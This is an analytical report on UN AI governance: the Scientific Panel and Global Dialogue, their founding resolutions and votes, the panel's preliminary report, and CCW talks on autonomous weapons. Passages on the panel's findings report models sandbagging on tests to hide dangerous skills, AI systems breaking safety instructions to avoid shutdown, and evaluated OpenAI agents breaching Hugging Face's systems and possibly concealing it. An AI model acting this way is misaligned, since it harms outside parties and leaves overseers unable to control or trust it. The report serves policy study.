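The plenary lasted less than three weeks. Under the June draft, the Secretary-General would propose all 40 members of the scientific panel and the Assembly would appoint them. It also required the panel's annual report to be "non-prescriptive", so the scientists could describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records.

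The same draft removed the names of the UN bodies that were to provide the panel's staff. Oweke's explanation is that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to expand their own mandates, and that governments did not want to entrust the panel to the UN's new digital office.

The other argument was about what the dialogue should produce. A meeting can end with a non-binding summary that its chairs issue without anyone's approval, or with a text that governments negotiate. The facilitators' drafts moved between different kinds of negotiated text.

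| Draft | Date in 2025 | What governments would work towards |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | 15 May | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Third revision | 24 June | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision | 17 July | A declaration reflecting "common understandings" |
| Final text | 26 August | "Common understandings" alone |

CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls the proposed resolution a contentious point and the last change to the text the most significant. The fourth revision, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for "intergovernmental negotiations", but the final text provides only for "consultations". The chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will hold these consultations. Governments can still agree on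 something substantial at that dialogue, but they are not required to produce a document.

In the last five weeks, negotiators also restored a reference to members nominated by governments and a limit of two members per nationality, both of which the fourth revision had dropped. Both are in the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). This looks like a trade in which governments wary of a global declaration got softer language and developing countries recovered some influence over the membership. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' bloc after the adoption, said that it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

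### The return of voting

The consensus of August 2025 lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly had to vote on the 40 people Guterres had proposed for the panel, and approved them 117 to 2 over strong American objections (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution less than two years earlier.

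In late November 2026, Russia proposed its own resolution on civilian AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI for development and addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. A committee's approval is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which normally takes the final vote in December.

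Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian state media that the draft's supporters wanted to build a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Ireland probably meant the review of the Global Digital Compact, at which governments will also consider the future of the panel and the dialogue. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural.

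Several of the governments that voted no had welcomed the panel a year earlier, so the vote was not a rejection of the panel itself. They seem to have been more worried about who would shape the review. The committee decided twelve of its thirteen texts that day by recorded vote, so the division over AI was not unusual. Still, a text on AI can now pass with the support of 79 of the 193 members, and such a text carries much less political weight than one sponsored by both the United States and China.

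### Whether the texts have changed anything

None of the four texts created a fund. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. The UN budget is one of the few matters on which the Assembly can bind its members, but it chose not to require them to pay more for this work.

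Zambia supported both the American and the Chinese resolutions. It was one of the original sponsors of the American resolution, and it hosted a meeting with China on building AI skills. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* links that meeting to the Chinese resolution. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue.

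Effects on national policy are harder to trace. A country that has adopted an AI strategy since 2024 may have been following the Assembly's advice, copying its neighbours or responding to its own voters. The two lead sponsors are a better test because they had the most reason to take the texts seriously. The resolutions do not seem to have constrained the United States in at least two areas. It encouraged other governments to promote incident reporting but has largely left the reporting of AI accidents to its own companies. It also co-sponsored the call for a non-discriminatory business environment but has since tightened its controls on chips for China.

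The texts have had more effect on vocabulary. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the two governments described good AI in different words. By July, China had put the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" into its own resolution, and a year later the phrase was the first topic on the dialogue's list. Shared terms save diplomats from reopening old arguments in each new text. But governments may still mean different things by "safe", and the missing reference to privacy suggests that they do on some points.

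Critics consider these agreements too vague to matter. Oweke says that governments adopted a "vague" resolution in August 2025 out of political expediency, and that it left open how the panel would make its rules of procedure. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) call the same resolution a "timely and substantive step" because it created two institutions when governments could agree on little else.

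Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to different paragraphs of the resolutions. The advice to governments on testing, human rights and technology transfer has had little visible effect. The paragraphs that begin with "establishes" worked. The panel has 40 members and has published a report, and the dialogue has met. The text is vague partly because a resolution that set detailed rules for the panel, or promised a negotiated declaration, would probably not have passed without a vote.

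The two institutions are not permanent, however. The panel's members serve for three years, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. A simple majority could probably keep them going, but voluntary contributions depend on governments' willingness to give, and the United States, Japan, Switzerland and Norway all voted against the most recent text meant to support the two bodies.

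## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Each year the panel assesses the evidence on AI, and governments then discuss it with companies, researchers and campaign groups at the Global Dialogue. Neither body can make rules or deal with military AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

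### How the UN chose the 40 experts

Secretary-General Guterres began selecting the panel with a public call for candidates. The UN General Assembly's rules required him to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and sexes, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026), there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then proposed 40 names to the Assembly.

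The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. By the UN's regional groups, 15 members come from Western states, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's membership, so a proportional panel would have about three more African members.

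Members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029, and must promise not to take instructions from any government. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution leaves open who judges these disclosures, whether the public can read them and when a member should sit out a discussion. These gaps matter because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The nationality limit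 does little to restrict such ties, since only two members are listed as American and at least two of the four must therefore be listed under other countries.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the panel. The General Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, and it filled two seats on a UN oversight body that way at the same meeting. The panel appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The Associated Press reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

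The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century. The Inquirer reported that the American mission also refused to cede authority over AI and criticised the panel's selection as nontransparent.

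The charge of overreach is weak against the panel, since its members cannot regulate or even recommend policy. The complaint about transparency is more reasonable, because the UN had to publish its selection criteria but Guterres did not have to explain why he chose these 40 people over the other candidates. However, the G77 bloc of developing countries had also insisted on a transparent, merit-based selection, and it welcomed his list in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

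Ukraine objected only to the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that the expert's close links to Russian institutions and his role in managing a leading state-owned bank raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39. Britain asked the new members to agree on how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. China asked them to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue".

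### What the preliminary report found

The panel finished its first report less than four months after it first met. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They sorted their findings into seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting on its own, and methods of evaluation are falling behind |
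| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where infrastructure and trained people are in place |
| Economic implications | The potential gains are large, but it is unsettled who will receive them |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents greatly widen the range of possible attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion by AI at scale weakens people's shared sense of what is true |
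| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | People use chatbots for company and mental health well ahead of evidence that this is safe |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few measure their real-world effect |

The panel concluded that progress in AI capabilities had not slowed and might be speeding up. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

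Such scores are hard to interpret, and the panel gives the reasons as much attention as the scores. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and could hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly. Developers also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel therefore considers that assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

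The panel's most concrete evidence of danger is about cybersecurity. In spring 2026 a model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The makers of the Firefox browser used advanced models to look for weaknesses and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers could use the same skill to break in. The panel also found no reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous AI agents and no scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions.

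The findings on inequality take up more of the report than those on loss of control. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment.

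### How the panel handles disagreement

Where studies conflict, the panel's members usually present the results side by side. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

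The panel reports widely different forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth without choosing between them. Some estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in a scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel separately lists evidence gaps where its members could not draw a confident conclusion, including how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons.

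Disagreement among the members themselves is much harder to see. A disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. It names no member as having reservations, so a reader cannot tell whether the two Chinese members, the Russian member and the four from American technology firms accept the passages on surveillance or market concentration. The report also does not describe how members settled their differences, although Britain had asked them to make this public.

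The mandate also forbids the panel to prescribe policy, but in places its members come close to doing so. They write that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". They also call a UN-based platform for talks between developers and governments a promising option. Guterres, whom the mandate does not bind, went further and urged leaders to act on the evidence "together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

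### The evidence dilemma

The report is organized around the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they restrict a technology, but AI develops so fast that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A government that acts early may ban something harmless or regulate the wrong thing, but if it waits, the harm may already have happened or millions of people may already depend on the system. Drug regulators avoid much of this problem by keeping a medicine off the market until independent tests are complete. The panel notes that AI has no comparable system of independent assessment.

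The members think the dilemma is serious but can be eased. They suggest testing models in realistic settings instead of with quizzes, giving trusted outside evaluators deeper access, monitoring models after release, and keeping databases of incidents. All of these would shorten the time between a danger appearing and someone documenting it.

Within weeks, an incident tested how quickly the panel could respond. In July its members had written that AI systems broke their safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. That summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems. On 21 September the panel responded with its first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the case had combined a misaligned goal, the capability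 to pursue it and an environment that allowed it in a real system.

The brief offers two explanations for the incident. The simpler is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that companies' current training methods can give agents their own goals, so that they deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which would give governments a stronger claim to be involved than if it were a matter for each company.

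The panel published the brief in the same season as the incident it addressed, while world leaders were in New York for the Assembly's debate. Publishing this quickly meant less checking, so the panel faced a small version of the dilemma it describes between speed and thoroughness. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version.

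### Comparison with the climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

The Scientific Panel resembles both the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's best-known scientific body, and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The report grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to the UK government, academics wrote the report, a secretariat collected comments from civil society and industry, and the chair and writers decided which comments to accept.

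| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The UN General Assembly | Governments, through two UN bodies | 30 countries at Bletchley |
| Role of governments | Nominate candidates and appoint members | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries | None over the content |
| Time per report | One year; the first took four months | Six to seven years | Interim report after six months, full report after fifteen |
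| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |

The IPCC's process would be too slow for AI. A seven-year assessment that ended in 2026 would have begun in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. But in that process governments approve the summaries of climate science, which makes it hard for them to dismiss the findings later. No government has approved the AI panel's findings, so any government can ignore them with little consequence. The United States had already voted against the panel's membership before the panel wrote anything.

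The AI panel's method is closer to that of the safety report. Both leave the text to the experts, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition of the safety report, including for the evidence dilemma. The UN panel mainly adds broader coverage and the standing that comes with a mandate from the whole General Assembly. The safety report concentrates on the risks of advanced systems, while the UN panel also covers farming, schools and languages, which matter more to most of its readers. Its co-chairs may brief governments at the Assembly up to twice a year, and EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) records that they did so on 19 June 2026. Governments can comment at these briefings but cannot change the text.

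The panel is not entirely separate from the UN, though the UN does not review or approve its findings. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from other agencies, even though governments had been reluctant to let the office run it. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content.

### How the Global Dialogue works

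The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It is always held alongside another UN conference, which saves money and brings in people who were travelling anyway. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. For 2026 they were the UN ambassadors of Estonia, Rein Tammsaar, and El Salvador, Egriselda López.

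Their mandate lists seven topics: safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, the wider social and economic effects of AI, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software and models. The co-chairs grouped these into a few clusters for discussion. Afterwards they wrote, in their own names, a non-binding summary that governments did not negotiate.

The timetable left little time for debate. The United Nations programme for the first morning gave the panel one hour to present its report and government speakers two hours, followed by one hour for everyone else. If every national delegation had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. In the afternoon, the sessions on AI's opportunities and AI divides ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation could attend only one of them.

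### Geneva, July 2026

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that over 3,000 people took part. Governments of 163 countries sent delegations, and the participants included more than 60 ministers and representatives of over 1,000 organisations. The European Union's figures are higher, with EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) giving more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The figures may differ because one source counted registrations and the other attendance. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and called the meeting a "unique moment", according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

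China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, represented the country in the session on AI divides, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The choice of subject fits China's 2024 resolution and its request to the panel in February. The United States does not seem to have published a statement from the meeting. The best guide to its view is what its officials had said that winter, when they called the Dialogue an overreach and, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), rejected global rules altogether.

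As a result, the two countries that build nearly all frontier models contributed little to the discussion of them. Before the meeting, Tammsaar had pointed out that the leading developers are in two countries, which "leaves other countries with a lot of questions", according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The discussion moved towards what the other countries lack. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the meeting as being about the risks of a widening technological gap.

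The co-chairs published their summary in September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills still decide who can develop and govern AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
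- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring countries together.

None of the four mentions losing control of AI agents, testing frontier models or reporting incidents. Yet the central warning on the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The report was published five days before the meeting opened, so many delegations must have written their speeches before reading it. A more basic reason for the omissions is that most governments have no frontier developer to regulate but are already short of computing power.

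### Objections to the UN process

The Geneva dialogue could be criticized as a talking shop. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars point out that without some shared understanding of the problem, a dialogue becomes a set of "concurrent monologues". They found little in governments' statements about where states could address AI as a danger to peace and security. They were more hopeful about access to technology, a recurring theme on which the UN could plausibly deliver some commitments.

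López replies that the Dialogue is the first UN platform for discussing AI governance, and *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls it a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. This defence draws support from a UN estimate, cited by the panel, that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. At least 163 delegations came to Geneva, so many of those countries must have attended. The first meeting offers no evidence on whether attendance gives them any influence over American or Chinese companies.

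Human rights divided the speakers more than the summary suggests. The legal scholars found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law. But leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition to them. Japan, for example, belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, and this group of 41 countries urged governments to anchor AI governance in human rights law. The summary does include human rights as an area of agreement, but it emphasizes children, the part of the subject that governments find easiest to support.

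Both bodies are short of money, which leaves them open to suspicion. In its report, the panel thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. This does not show that anyone softened a finding, and four days earlier the panel had published a harsh assessment of an OpenAI failure. But because the panel's main asset is its credibility, it would be safer with regular UN funding, which the Assembly did not provide.

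The panel's lack of powers harms its science more than its politics. Members may only synthesise existing research and cannot inspect a model, demand a company's test results or commission an experiment, so they depend on the disclosures that they describe as inadequate. Supporters can answer that the IPCC has no powers either, and Oweke credits the climate and biodiversity bodies with helping to spur collective action. The comparison is limited, however, because scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission.

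### New York, May 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

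The new co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors, who could describe disagreements in their summary without resolving them. They must run the consultations on "common understandings" that the founding resolution calls for, in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs recorded that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of the issues to be settled. Development and child protection look like the easiest subjects to agree on. A sentence on frontier models would be more useful, but the United States, which objects to the forum itself, would have to at least acquiesce to it.

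According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel plans a fuller report for the New York meeting. Members also intend to publish further briefs on pressing issues, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide their consultations. To be useful for that, the report would have to appear well before May. If it comes out five days before the meeting, as the 2026 report did, diplomats will have done most of their negotiating without it.

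## Military AI and autonomous weapons at the UN

The General Assembly left military uses out of its resolutions on civilian AI and out of the Scientific Panel's mandate. Governments discuss them in the UN's disarmament bodies, often with defence ministry lawyers present. The legal starting point also differs, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight, already applies to every weapon, and states have been adding treaties on particular weapons since the nineteenth century. The separation probably also suits the large military powers, which have little reason to discuss their weapons programmes at a meeting as open as the Global Dialogue.

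Most of the disarmament talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Armies also use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies and suggest targets. Weapons are not autonomous if an officer approves each target the AI suggests, even if the officer approves a hundred in a day with little thought. The UN's main negotiation therefore does not cover a large part of military AI.

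### The expert group and its consensus rule

The negotiation on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add protocols to the convention, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. They adopted the newest protocol in 2003. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

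Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2021 a Review Conference, which members hold every five years, told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, considered this mandate far too weak after eight years of talks.

In 2023 members gave the group a firmer task. It had to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and report to the next Review Conference at the end of 2026. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An "instrument" can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted no new law could work on the same draft, which they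 did for 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

### What the text contains

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

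Before the adoption, In den Bosch said in a session that the United Nations transcribed that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". A weapon falls outside the description if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, but inside if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and let it select which tanks to attack.

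The description may cover too many components. Earlier drafts covered only those "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final version covers those "operating together" with it. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a modern network, data from one sensor may pass through an analysis program to a weapon elsewhere, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could mean that a general-purpose sensor counts as part of an autonomous weapon and needs a legal review.

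Under the rules, a system that meets the description falls into one of two tiers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, sets out the tiers most clearly.

- **Prohibited.** States may not use systems that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Nor may they use a system in an attack if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires.
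- **Regulated.** States may use all other systems, with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, make sure that someone can switch the system off in time or that it disables itself, and keep it from significantly changing its own mission.

The draft's prohibitions add little to existing law, which already bans inherently indiscriminate weapons. The limits on time, area and targets would change more in practice, but the draft introduces them with "should", whereas the prohibitions are absolute. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has sought an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the draft only advises states to restrict the systems to military objects.

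The phrase "judgement and control" combines two positions. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. American policy refers to human judgement, which a commander can exercise when setting a mission's limits, without controlling each shot. The final report uses both words, as "control and human judgment", but governments interpret them differently. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye said that it did not interpret them as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text should not become the basis for a treaty.

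### The last day of drafting

The group adopted a weaker text than it had been discussing. According to a Washington Post investigation, relayed in a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Tan, 2026), American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed in a closed meeting on the final day. The investigation drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The deleted passages required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", asked users to take account of ethics, and provided for a human to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

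Austria supports part of this account on the record. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. Austria did not name the delegations. It still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on what remained, and Human Rights Watch also judged the text a sufficient foundation in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), up from 42 that had backed a joint statement a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

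### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Before it opened, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries from different regions wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

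*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over successive drafts. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whether or not the reader does.

| Stage | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
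| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also holds the United States responsible, for weakening the proposal earlier in the week. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to both countries, though Russia's part on the last night is better documented.

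The outcome goes slightly further than 2021's. Members must now elaborate "an instrument", not just "possible measures", and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a commitment to develop rules by 2028. But members left open whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can block it when they decide on it.

The agreement on military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen dates from the Thursday of that week, when American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to write human control into law. The two positions are compatible, since the United States can endorse a principle and still refuse to let a treaty define it. But the resistance in Geneva suggests that the reported agreement would require little of the American armed forces.

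### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly cannot write rules for the CCW, but its votes show what most governments want. Draft resolutions on weapons go through the First Committee, which handles disarmament, before they reach the full Assembly.

| Subject and date | For–against–abstaining | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | US for; China abstained |
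| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | US for; China did not oppose |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | US against; China did not oppose |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | US against; China did not oppose |
| Military AI in general, Assembly, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Both for |
| AI in nuclear command and control, Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | US against; China apparently abstained |

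After Trump returned to office, the United States went from supporting UN resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them. The resolutions it had supported asked mainly for a report on governments' views and for consultations in New York. The October 2026 resolution called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations". It passed over the opposition of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Washington and Moscow had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Asked about Schialer's mandate, a State Department spokesman said the department did not comment on ongoing negotiations.

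Russia gave its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate said that IHL already covers weapons that use AI, that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China, in a much shorter statement, supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not mention a treaty. It has long described the CCW as the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, which helps to explain why it abstained in 2023, when the Assembly was opening a parallel discussion in New York.

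The resolution on military AI in general was easier to support. The Netherlands and South Korea led it. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for a report on governments' views.

The nuclear vote seems inconsistent with the Lima statement of a year earlier, possibly because the Assembly's text is broader. It addresses the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, including the systems that inform a leader's decision. A government modernising those systems could accept the Lima statement and still object to the broader resolution. The change of administration is another possible explanation.

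### What Washington and Beijing would ban

Neither the United States nor China wants to ban autonomous weapons as a class. The United States holds that international humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids the weapons that deserve a ban. In 2023 it and several allies proposed draft articles that would bar states from using autonomous weapons that inherently cannot be used in compliance with IHL. For other autonomous weapons, the proposal relied on good design, testing and training.

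The Pentagon applies the same approach at home through a directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Biden administration updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon broadly, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. It bans no class of such weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many new systems. Some of its provisions resemble ones that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva. The policy may soon loosen. In June 2026 Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, and the government had not published one by late September, Tan reports.

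China sounds stricter. In 2018 its diplomats said that they supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. A Chinese working paper of 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task;
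- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what humans expected.

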